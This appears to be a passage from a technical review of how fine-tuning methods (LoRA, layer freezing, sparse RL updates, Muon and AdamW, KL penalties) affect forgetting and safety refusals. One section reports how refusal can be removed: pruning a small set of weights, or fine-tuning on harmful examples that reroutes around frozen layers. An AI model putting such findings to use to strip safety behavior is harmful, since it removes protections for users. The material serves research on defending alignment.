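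Mou and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for full training and 10⁻⁵ for LoRA, because high rates cause forgetting in full training and low rates slow LoRA down. Their full runs still lost ability at one-fiftieth of the rate used in the reasoning-model study, so an excessive rate cannot fully explain the loss there.

They attribute LoRA's success to the adapter reading input directions nearly perpendicular to the strongest input directions of the original weights. Overlaps were typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 after full training. But B starts random, and random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In a model like Llama 8B, with 4,096 dimensions, comparing eight random directions with the eight strongest in every matrix would give a largest overlap of about 0.06. Much of the low overlap may therefore be left over from the start of training,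 although adapters trained on finance and code overlapped more than the safety adapter did.

Direct tests of the geometric explanation gave mixed results. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the overlapping part from finished adapters, the models became less safe. Scaling up the remainder restored safety, and the best result beat ordinary LoRA in mathematics and science. In programming, it was slightly better on one test and slightly worse on the other.

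The two studies' conclusions about rank also conflict. Mou and colleagues found that very high ranks weakened the safety gain and very low ranks reduced ability more, whereas the regression theory predicts that excess rank reduces ability. With α fixed at 16, a higher rank means a smaller update under Adam, which would weaken the safety gain and preserve more ability, as they observed.

### When LoRA forgets more

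A later result contradicts the idea that LoRA generally protects what a model already knows. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) trained models on a mixture of school mathematics, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa. They updated one matrix in each feed-forward layer, either directly (which they call dense training) or through LoRA. The table gives the perplexity of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the training mixture and on encyclopedia text and code outside it, where lower is better.

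| Training | Mixture | Encyclopedia text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 3.98 | 13.89 | 3.98 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 4.00 | 11.55 | 4.12 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 3.66 | 11.73 | 4.10 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 3.47 | 12.18 | 4.25 |
| LoRA, rank 3,072 | 3.98 | 18.55 | 7.03 |

At rank 3,072, the maximum for these matrices, LoRA can make every change that dense training can, so the two methods have the same Pareto front. They also fitted the mixture equally well, but LoRA did much worse on both outside texts and on new mathematics and translation examples, so dense training had reached a better point. At rank 32, with almost the same fit to the mixture, LoRA did better than dense training on encyclopedia text and slightly worse on code, so which method forgot less depended on the test.

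A Qwen model with half a billion parameters showed a similar pattern. At its maximum rank, LoRA fitted the mixture better than dense training (4.77 against 5.64) but forgot more. At ranks from 4 to 512, it kept more of the encyclopedia text than dense training did, but less of the code. This dense run had a lower learning rate and about a quarter as many steps, so the difference at maximum rank could reflect a change in the balance between fitting and forgetting.

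Sawada and Goyal also trained the small Qwen model on single tasks. In two of them, LoRA and dense training used the same learning rate and batch size. On translation, LoRA at maximum rank did worse than dense training on all three measures, with a perplexity of 49.4 on encyclopedia text against 28.9. On Hausa it learned less and forgot less, as in earlier comparisons of LoRA and full training.

Sawada and Goyal explain this by how evenly an adapter uses its rank. The effective rank is a smooth count of the patterns in a weight change, and it equals r when all r patterns are equally strong. On the mixture, the small model's adapter had a rank of 896 but an effective rank of only 361. When they added a reward for a higher effective rank, the effective rank rose to 888, perplexity on encyclopedia text fell from 19.6 to 14.6, and the fit to the mixture improved slightly. Spreading the change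 over more patterns coincided with less forgetting, which is hard to reconcile with the view that full training harms reasoning because its changes have a high rank.

Both explanations may understate how much the size of the update matters. Sawada and Goyal kept α at twice the rank, so by the earlier formula Adam's first step was about ten times longer at rank 3,072 than at rank 32. They also tried an adapter that caps the strength of each pattern without rewarding effective rank. It lowered perplexity on encyclopedia text to 15.7, achieving most of the reduction they got with the reward. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effect of spreading the change from the effect of limiting its size.

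## Frozen layers and sparse updates

LoRA limits how each weight matrix can change. Developers can also freeze some weights and train the rest as usual. Freezing a weight removes its entry from every objective's gradient, so the objectives that depend most on the frozen weights lose the most influence.

### What freezing removes

Suppose a model has two layers with one parameter each, and two objectives with coefficients w₁ = w₂ = 1 have gradients g₁ = (4, 1) and g₂ = (1, 4). Both gradients have length √17, so the objectives have equal influence overall. If the developer freezes the first layer, only the second layer's components, 1 and 4, remain. The first objective then has a quarter of the second's influence, although the coefficients haven't changed. The developer would have to quadruple w₁ to restore the balance.

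A step of gradient descent lowers each loss by 25η when both layers are trainable, but it lowers L₁ by only 5η and L₂ by 20η when the first layer is frozen. The imbalance is worse when the objectives conflict. If g₂ is (−1, −4) instead, training both layers still lowers each loss by 9η, but training only the second layer lowers L₂ by 12η and raises L₁ by 3η.

In general, freezing multiplies the update by a mask M, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each trained weight and a 0 for each frozen one:

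Δθ = −ηMP(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂)

The share of objective i's squared gradient that survives is

ρᵢ = ‖Mgᵢ‖² / ‖gᵢ‖²

In the example, ρ is 6% for the first objective and 94% for the second.

The same formula applies to masks that select individual weights within a layer. Suppose two objectives have gradients (4, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 4) over four weights, and a developer trains only the two weights with the largest gradients for the first objective. The mask keeps 91% of the first objective's squared gradient and 9% of the second's. Training two weights chosen at random would keep half of each on average. A mask that selects the weights most important to one objective therefore tends to favor that objective, unless the others rely on the same weights.

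Freezing a weight can slow training without restricting what the model can learn to do. If a model's output is the product *ab* and both factors start at 1, freezing *a* halves the output's initial rate of change, but changing *b* can still bring the output to any value.

### Telling reweighting from lost capacity

A model with frozen layers may do worse on an objective because the mask removed most of that objective's gradient, or because there are too few trainable weights to satisfy all the objectives. In the two-layer example, raising w₁ restores the balance. If no coefficient restores the lost performance, even in a long training run, a shortage of trainable weights is the more likely cause.

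Experiments on frozen layers and sparse updates should train the same number of weights in different places, so that a difference between runs reflects which weights are trainable. Random masks of the same size provide a baseline, since they keep about the same share of every objective's gradient unless a few weights hold most of an objective's gradient. Researchers should also compare models at the same loss on the new task. A partly frozen model often learns more slowly, so after a fixed number of steps it may have kept more of its old behavior only because it has learned less.

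### Which layers to train for refusal

Xue and Mirzasoleiman met the first of these conditions when they taught their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse. They put rank-1 adapters on 16 of its 48 layers at a time and compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning across ten checkpoints:

| Trained layers | Trade-off between safety and reasoning |
|---|---|
| 5–20 | Clearly worse than training all layers |
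| 17–32 | Equal to all layers in mathematics and science, slightly worse in programming |
| 25–40 | Clearly worse than training all layers |

Each run trained the same number of weights, so a difference in capacity is unlikely to explain the result. However, the middle range shares layers 17–20 with the early range and layers 25–32 with the late range, so only layers 21–24 are unique to it. Those four layers may be especially important, or refusal training may need layers from both sides of them. A run that trained sixteen layers chosen at random from across the model would have been a useful comparison.

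They also varied which feed-forward matrices they trained. In this model, each feed-forward layer has an up-projection and a gate projection that both expand the layer's input. The layer multiplies the two results, and a down-projection shrinks the product back to the original size. Training only the up-projections gave about as good a trade-off as training all three matrices, and a better one in programming. Training only the gate projections or only the down-projections gave a worse trade-off. A rank-1 adapter has the same number of weights on any of the three matrices, so the comparison between training each one alone is also matched for size. Adding adapters to the attention layers made little difference.

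These results could mean that the refusal gradient interferes little with reasoning in the middle up-projections but still gives a large gain in refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't measure the gradients and ran these comparisons on one model.

### Freezing the weights that carry refusal

Other researchers have tried the reverse, freezing the parts of a model that seem responsible for refusal before training it on something else. This protection is useful because even harmless data can erode refusal. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions, and its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. The weights drifted toward those that training on harmful answers would have produced. Most of the drop in safety came late in training, after much of this drift.

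*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) identifies a block of neighboring middle layers crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones. Freezing these layers during fine-tuning led to far fewer harmful answers than full fine-tuning, with similar performance on the new task. This is the main evidence that freezing layers can protect safety behavior, though it comes from a small number of models.

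In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored each weight of Llama 2 7B Chat by its size times the gradient of a loss, which estimates how much the loss would change without that weight. They computed one set of scores on refusals and another on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Removing these weights, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from zero to over 90%, while the model kept most of its general ability.

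Freezing the weights most important for refusal protected the model much less than this result might suggest. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered after fine-tuning on harmless instructions:

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

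Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. The table has no runs with randomly frozen weights, so the protection at 10 examples could come from training fewer weights rather than from freezing the right ones. At 67%, the frozen set must also include many weights that matter for much more than refusal.

Choosing which weights to freeze by their importance for refusal may be part of the problem. That importance depends only on the refusal loss, whereas the damage from a training step depends on the product of the refusal gradient and the new task's gradient. To prevent the most damage, a developer would freeze the weights where that product is most negative, which are not necessarily the weights that currently produce refusals.

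### Damage that moves to other layers

In a newer, better-controlled study, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models from four families on small sets of harmful examples. They located the damage by copying the original model's internal state into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, until refusals returned. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the training. For comparison, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model.

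The freeze helped when the data contained few harmful examples. On the four models in this test, it preserved more refusals on average than the comparison freeze did, so the position of the frozen layers mattered as well as their number. When harmful examples made up 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset, a Llama model with frozen layers still refused most harmful requests and learned its new task. At 15%, it refused few of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect against harmful examples that enter the data by accident, but not against someone who chooses how many to include.

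After training on a hundred harmful examples, all six models refused almost nothing, whether or not layers were frozen. In the Llama model, freezing the first 18 of 32 layers meant that refusals could be restored at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15. Across runs with different numbers of frozen layers, the total weight change shrank to about half its size without freezing, but the matrices that could still change moved about one and a half times as far. This is fairly direct evidence that training compensated for the frozen layers by changing the others, which had enough capacity to remove refusal by themselves.

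The freeze still had some effect at a hundred examples. A separate safety classifier rated the frozen models' answers less harmful than those of unfrozen models, and the comparison freeze produced almost none of this improvement. The share of answers that were rated safe but contained no standard refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%, an increase that counting only explicit refusals would have missed. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning.

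Lee and colleagues also froze the layers that *Safety Layers* had identified in four models. After training on harmful examples, the models refused at most 19% of harmful requests, down from over 92%. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave similar results. These findings are consistent with the earlier success with ordinary data, because training on that data puts less direct pressure on refusal.

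Freezing can also make the new task harder to learn, and *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) attributes this drawback to all defenses of this kind. *RefusalGuard* (2026) instead stabilizes the parts of the model's internal representations that mediate refusal and leaves the weights free to adapt. This addresses rerouting more directly than freezing does, because a change in any layer can disturb those representations.

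### Sparsity that nobody chose

A developer chooses which weights to freeze before training, and those weights cannot change. Reinforcement learning can leave most weights unchanged even when all of them are trainable. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and related preference methods left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning updates were spread fairly evenly over nearly all matrices and, unlike LoRA updates, had almost full rank.

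These figures depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 10⁻⁵, which can hide real changes in small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a test that adjusts for each weight's size and finds that 36% to 92% of weights are unchanged after reinforcement learning, still far more than after supervised training. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) contradicts the finding that changes are spread evenly across layers, reporting that most occur in the intermediate ones.

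Next, Mukherjee and colleagues went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed in the full run. The new models scored 1.6 and 2.4 points higher on average than the fully trained ones, and 94% and 90.5% of their weights matched those of the fully trained models. But the frozen weights had to match, because neither run changed them. If a full run changes about a fifth of the weights, 94% agreement means that nearly a third of those ended up with different values. The set of weights to train also came from a completed run with the same objective, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could choose the set in advance or reuse it for other objectives.

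Their overlap measurements suggest that reusing a mask would be risky. They trained the same model on general preference data and on mathematics data. The general run changed 36.7% of the weights and the mathematics run changed 14.6%. A mask from the mathematics run would include only 26.7% of the weights that the general run changed. That is more than the 14.6% expected by chance, but the mask would still freeze the rest.

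### Rounding and the optimizer

The unchanged weights did receive gradients. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the gradient entries were nonzero at each step, yet about 99% of the weights kept the same value in BF16. Models commonly use this 16-bit format to compute their outputs. A change must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to show up in BF16, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At their learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, Adam would need about 26 steps in the same direction to change the weight that much. The training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small steps accumulate, but these steps affect the model's outputs only once the rounded value changes.

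Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability, which requires little change to the weights. Removing the KL penalty only lowered the share of unchanged weights from 69.8% to 68.8%. Their account is consistent with the rounding explanation, because rounding is most likely to erase small or inconsistent updates.

The optimizer matters much more. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with four optimizers. The scores are averages over six tests:

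| Optimizer | Divides by gradient size | Weights changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | 8.7% | 69.5 |
| RMSProp (Adam without momentum) | Yes | 13.5% | 71.1 |
| SGD | No | 0.01% | 70.0 |
| SGD with momentum | No | 0.01% | 67.3 |

SGD matched AdamW's score while changing hundreds of times fewer weights. Many of AdamW's changes were evidently unnecessary for this task. The number of weights that change depends on whether the optimizer divides by the gradient's size, because the division enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise hide.

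Rounding could also change the effect of a coefficient. Suppose two objectives have coefficients of 1 and 0.05 and act on separate weights, and that the weights and their steady, unscaled gradients are the same size for both. Under SGD, the second objective needs twenty times as many steps before any of its weights take a new BF16 value, so it might have no effect in a short run. Under Adam, both objectives need the same number of steps because the coefficients cancel. None of these studies tested training on competing objectives, so the size of this effect is unknown.

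The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) found that, in reinforcement learning on mathematics, forgetting was more closely associated with the KL divergence from the starting model than with the size of the weight change.

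## Muon, AdamW and how much earlier training survives

When a model is fine-tuned on new data, the loss usually has no term for preserving what it learned earlier. Preserving earlier behavior then has a nominal weight of zero, yet most models keep a good deal of it. How much they keep depends partly on the learning rate, the length of the run and the optimizer, which together act like an implicit weight on preserving it.

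One parameter is enough to show this. Suppose it starts at 0, the best value for an old loss ½θ², and gradient descent then minimizes only a new loss, ½(θ − 1)². After T small steps with learning rate η, the parameter reaches 1 − exp(−ηT). A finished run on both losses would end at the same place if the new loss had a weight of 1 and the old one had a weight of

w_old = 1/(exp(ηT) − 1)

With ηT = 1 this implied weight is 0.58. Tripling the learning rate cuts it to 0.05.

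When a model has many parameters, the effect of a parameter change on the old loss depends on the change's direction as well as its size. If the model starts near a minimum of the old loss, the gradient of that loss is close to zero, so a change Δ raises it by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Two changes that lower the new loss equally can therefore raise the old loss by very different amounts, and the optimizer influences which change a run makes.

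### How Muon equalizes directions

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, and the developers of several large models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have since used it for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Adam rescales each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running sum M of recent gradients and works on the strengths of its rank-one patterns, the singular values:

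M = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U and V hold the directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strengths. Muon sets every nonzero strength to 1 and takes the step

ΔW = −ηUVᵀ

Suppose two equally weighted objectives, L₁ and L₂, drive separate directions in a 2-by-2 matrix. The gradient of L₁ is 10 times a matrix whose entries are all ½. The gradient of L₂ is a matrix with ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere. Their sum has rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5).

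| Optimizer | Strengths in the step | Fall in L₁ | Fall in L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 10 and 1 | 100η | 1η |
| Adam, first step | 2 and 0 | 20η | 0 |
| Muon | 1 and 1 | 10η | 1η |

All four entries of the sum are positive, so Adam moves them equally and the weaker objective has no effect on Adam's first step. Muon gives both patterns the same strength, which raises the effective weight of L₂ tenfold relative to L₁. If a developer cuts the coefficient on L₂ to 0.1, Muon still takes the same step. Under Muon, a coefficient cancels out in directions that only one objective affects, much as it cancels out under Adam for parameters that only one objective affects.

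In practice Muon only approximates this. Computing U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so the software scales M to length 1 and then applies a polynomial several times. In the version that Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, describe, each of five rounds changes a strength x to

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Strengths of 10 and 1 become 0.70 and 0.71. But each round multiplies a strength by at most about 3.4, so five rounds cannot fully restore a very weak one. Cutting the coefficient on L₂ to 0.001 leaves its pattern with a strength of about 0.05. Very small coefficients therefore regain some effect, as they do under Adam when gradients fall below ε.

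Muon also keeps no average of squared gradients, so it avoids Adam's lag of thousands of steps after an objective's weight changes. This applies only to the hidden layers' weight matrices. AdamW usually still trains the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization parameters.

Equalizing the strengths of an update's directions could damage earlier behavior, because it spreads each step over many directions, some of which carry little except noise. It could also protect that behavior, because it keeps the weights from moving far in any one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning on mathematics, Muon's weight changes had an average stable rank of 359 to 656, compared with 5 to 19 for AdamW's. Muon's changes were larger in total, but their strongest direction was weaker than AdamW's in all four models.

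### Fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (May 2026), Liu, Wang and Zhang reported that a model forgets less if it is fine-tuned with the same optimizer used to pretrain it. They pretrained two GPT-2-sized models with 123 million parameters on 8 billion tokens, one with AdamW and the other with Muon. They then fine-tuned both models with each optimizer on mathematics, instructions and code. For each combination, they tested four or five learning rates and several checkpoints per run, and measured forgetting by the loss on web text like that used in pretraining.

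The researchers plotted whole trade-off curves between learning and forgetting, so the optimizers can be compared at equal loss on the new task. Fine-tuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining caused less forgetting for both pretrained models and on all three tasks. Stochastic gradient descent learned the tasks reasonably well but caused much more forgetting at equal loss. The researchers repeated part of the test on Llama 2 7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, and the pretraining optimizer again did better: AdamW gave a better trade-off curve than either Muon or LoRA.

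They explain this through the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. A weight change ΔW changes a layer's output on an old input x by ΔWx, so they approximate forgetting as the average of ½‖ΔWx‖². In their models, AdamW produced sparser activations than Muon, with more of the total in a few entries. If every entry of ΔW has size η, as in Adam's first step, each output shifts by at most η times the sum of the input's absolute values. For an input of Euclidean length 1, that sum is 1 if a single entry is active and 32 if 1,024 entries are equally active. Adam-like updates therefore cause relatively little forgetting in a model with sparse activations. The bound on the output change from a Muon update depends only on the input's length, so sparsity doesn't affect it.

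They prove that the matching optimizer comes within a constant factor of the least possible forgetting if activations closely follow the pretraining optimizer's geometry. They acknowledge that this assumption may be somewhat strong.

Also in May, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) ran a similar test in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* on two models with 561 million parameters, one pretrained with Adam and the other with Muon. They fine-tuned both on encyclopedia text, using the best learning rate for each optimizer. The Adam-pretrained model's perplexity fell to 0.710 of its starting value with Adam and 0.719 with Muon. The Muon-pretrained model's perplexity fell to 0.739 with Adam and 0.716 with Muon. These ratios measure learning on the new task, so a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers can slow that learning as well.

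For forgetting, they trained Llama 2 7B on mathematics and then tested it on five sets of commonsense questions:

| Training | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 63.5% |
| Full, Adam | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| Full, Muon | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6% | 57.7% |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6% | 56.9% |

In full fine-tuning, Muon learned less and forgot more, so the difference was not just a tradeoff between learning and forgetting. The two LoRA runs reached equal accuracy on the new task, and Muon forgot only 0.8 percentage points more. Qu and colleagues argue that a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers makes a model more sensitive to large updates, and that LoRA helps by limiting them. Consistent with this, Muon's best learning rate was lower on the Adam-pretrained model than on the Muon-pretrained one.

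*Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) reports that LoRA with Muon matched or beat ELLA and O-LoRA, two methods built to prevent forgetting, when a model learned a series of tasks. Muon spread each update over about 7 effective directions, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 for AdamW.

### When the cost of switching fades

In October, Zhao and colleagues asked whether a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers still matters after the broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. They pretrained models with 1.2 billion parameters, choosing at random between an AdamW step and a Muon step, and tested seven probabilities of choosing Muon. They varied the fine-tuning optimizer in the same way, which gave 49 combinations, and ran each with three fine-tuning seeds.

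With the best learning rate for each combination, using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning had almost no effect on the average score across six benchmarks. Using more Muon steps in fine-tuning generally helped, regardless of the pretraining optimizer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers can choose the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers largely independently.

Their results with more pretraining fit that conclusion less well. They ran the full grid only on models that had seen 24 billion tokens, but they also tested the pure optimizers after 193 billion:

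| Pretraining | AdamW fine-tuning | Muon fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7 | 27.6 |

With less pretraining, fine-tuning with Muon added 1.4 points to one model and 1.8 to the other. With more pretraining, it added nothing to the AdamW-pretrained model and 2.9 points to the Muon-pretrained one. The scores varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 between seeds, so using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning seems to have started to help as pretraining increased. However, there was only one pretrained model of each kind.

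Even at 24 billion tokens, forgetting depended on whether the optimizer matched the one used in pretraining. At a shared learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, the AdamW-pretrained model's loss on pretraining data rose by 0.49 with AdamW and 0.73 with Muon. The Muon-pretrained model's loss rose by 0.36 with AdamW and 0.38 with Muon. However, a shared learning rate doesn't guarantee equal learning. Benchmark scores at this rate also tended to rise with the share of Muon steps, so some of the extra forgetting with Muon may have come with extra progress on the new data.

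In reinforcement learning on mathematics, Muon and AdamW reached similar scores, and their differences in forgetting were mostly within the variation between seeds. Muon's best learning rate there was two to four times AdamW's, so comparing them at one shared rate would have been misleading.

### How more pretraining reverses the gap

In November, Li, Gai and colleagues compared the pretrained models themselves to see which optimizer produces a better starting point for fine-tuning. Their study covers nearly 600 pretraining runs, on models with 30 to 600 million parameters, and about 29,000 fine-tuning runs. For each model, they plotted new-task loss against pretraining loss over a wide range of learning rates.

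Muon gave a lower pretraining loss at every budget. With little pretraining data it also gave the better curve after fine-tuning, but with enough data AdamW overtook it. The table shows how many pretraining tokens per parameter that took:

| Model size | Instructions | School math | Music | Advanced math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
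| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The smallest budget tested was five tokens per parameter, and a common estimate of the compute-optimal budget is 20 tokens per parameter. If the trend continues, AdamW would overtake Muon early in the pretraining of any large model, but 600 million parameters is still small.

The researchers also compared forgetting at a fixed amount of learning. At 40 tokens per parameter, they measured how much each model's pretraining loss had risen when its loss on advanced mathematics was 10% above the lowest that either optimizer had reached. The Muon-pretrained models forgot more relative to the AdamW-pretrained ones as model size increased. Muon's initial advantage in pretraining loss also shrank with size, so it offset less of the forgetting.

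A test with random noise supports the same conclusion. In all 36 combinations of model size and data budget, AdamW-pretrained models tolerated larger random weight changes than Muon-pretrained models, typically 1.4 times as large, before their loss rose by a set amount. Muon's advantage at small budgets therefore seems to come from starting at a lower loss rather than from greater resistance to weight changes.

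Li, Gai and colleagues trace this resistance to the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. They take the gap between the correct token's score and the average wrong score, and divide it by the spread of the wrong scores. Models with a higher ratio tolerated more noise, with a rank correlation of 0.83 over 72 models. The ratio was higher with Muon at small budgets and with AdamW at large ones.

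They also prove that the ratio shifts away from Muon as data grows, but the proof covers only a single step in a simplified memory and uses plain gradient descent instead of AdamW. When they tried a sign-based version of AdamW's first step in the same memory, it never overtook Muon in the range they tested. The theorem therefore offers little support for the result about AdamW, which rests on the experiments.

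AdamW still overtook Muon at large budgets when fine-tuning included an explicitly weighted retention objective. In 60-million-parameter models, the researchers either mixed 10% to 30% pretraining data into fine-tuning or penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for pretraining. Both methods reduced forgetting, and on two tasks they could delay the crossover from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter. In one case, Muon regained the lead at the largest budget.

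### Where the studies agree and conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the results are sorted by pretraining optimizer. The table shows which optimizer forgot less during full supervised fine-tuning:

| Study | AdamW-pretrained model | Muon-pretrained model | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and Zhang | AdamW | Muon | Trade-off curves |
| Qu and colleagues | AdamW | Not tested | Best rate for the new task |
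| Zhao and colleagues | AdamW | Nearly equal | One shared learning rate |
| Li, Gai and colleagues | AdamW | No consistent winner | Trade-off curves |

All four studies found that AdamW preserves more of an AdamW-pretrained model than Muon does, at sizes from 60 million to 7 billion parameters. Most open models were pretrained with AdamW, so it is the safer choice for full fine-tuning when retention matters. The evidence that Muon preserves more of a Muon-pretrained model is weaker and comes mainly from the 123-million-parameter model. Li, Gai and colleagues did not reproduce this result with 60 million parameters at any of their pretraining budgets, so the amount of pretraining is unlikely to explain why the findings differ.

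The studies disagree more about final performance. On Llama 2 7B, Qu and colleagues found Muon 4 points worse at school mathematics after training on mathematics alone. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on a broad mixture and found Muon 2 points better on the same test and 3 points better on average over six benchmarks. Both groups also tuned the learning rate, so the difference in fine-tuning data is the most likely cause. A broad mixture keeps training many of the abilities the benchmarks test, so forgetting lowers the scores less.

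The two latest studies are harder to reconcile on which optimizer gives the better base model. The trend Li, Gai and colleagues found implies that AdamW should lead at 1.2 billion parameters and 193 billion tokens, or about 160 tokens per parameter. At that scale, however, Zhao and colleagues' Muon-pretrained model scored 3 to 6 points higher than the AdamW one on benchmarks after fine-tuning. The results may conflict because Li, Gai and colleagues measured loss on old and new text, while Zhao and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy after much broader training.

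Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs give the reversal some support. The Muon-pretrained model's loss on pretraining data rose by about 0.04, compared with about 0.01 for the AdamW-pretrained model, but its learning rates were also two to four times as high. Plotting old loss against new loss for these larger models would show whether the reversal holds at their size.

### KL distance as a predictor of forgetting

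If optimizers matter because they change what a model does, changes in its behavior should predict forgetting better than changes in its weights. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the best of many predictors was the forward KL divergence on the new task, which compares the probabilities that the models before and after training give to each output, weighted by the output's probability under the earlier model. It scored 0.96, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Measures of weight change correlated only weakly with forgetting, since some large changes caused none and some small ones did.

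There is a reason to expect both success and failure. For a small weight change Δ,

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's outputs are on the prompts used for the measurement. Forgetting depends on the corresponding sensitivity for old prompts. If the new task's outputs depend only on one parameter and the old task's only on another, a change to the second parameter can destroy the old ability while the KL on new prompts stays at zero. The predictor works to the extent that the two kinds of prompts rely on the same parts of the model.

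Later results are less encouraging. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) notes that much of the earlier evidence came from synthetic tasks, and reports a correlation of only 0.52 across its own language models, methods and datasets. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a larger KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction following on another. Each of those correlations comes from six runs, so even the signs are uncertain.

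Zhao and colleagues found that in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning, a larger KL on the new task generally accompanied worse retention on six benchmarks but had no consistent relation to the loss on general text or chat. For all four starting models, the optimizer with the lower KL preserved slightly more benchmark performance. KL on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting, but it can't replace a test of the behavior in question.

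### What is known about refusals

None of the four optimizer studies reports a test of refusals or harmful answers. They measured loss on ordinary text and scores on benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, code and similar skills. These measures could almost completely miss a drop in refusals, because web text contains few requests that a model should refuse. Developers also usually train refusals after pretraining, so the optimizer worth matching might be the one used for safety training, which these studies don't test.

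*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) did measure safety after harmless fine-tuning, though it did not compare optimizers. The researchers rewrote harmless requests into versions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused at different rates, from 6% to 88%. They then trained the model to answer them. Training on versions the model had refused more often made it more harmful on separate, harmful requests. Training on the original requests barely changed its harmfulness score, which went from 1.01 to 1.00.

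All of these runs used the same LoRA settings and random seed, so the data probably caused the difference. The first-order formula implies that the preconditioner also affects how much refusal such training removes, so the same data could remove more or less refusal under Muon than under AdamW.

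## What the coefficients used in safety training fix

The learning rate, the KL coefficient, the share of safety examples in the data, and the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness all affect how much a model refuses after training. Each setting fixes something specific, but usually something narrower than the priority of one objective over another.

### The KL coefficient as an exchange rate

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes

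E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, π the model in training, π_ref the reference model and β the KL coefficient. If the model could represent any set of probabilities and training ran to the end, each answer y would have a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

A reward gap of Δr between two answers therefore multiplies the odds between them by exp(Δr/β). Suppose the reference model answers a prompt unsafely 20% of the time, and a safe answer earns one point more than an unsafe one:

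| β | Unsafe answers after training | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.21 |

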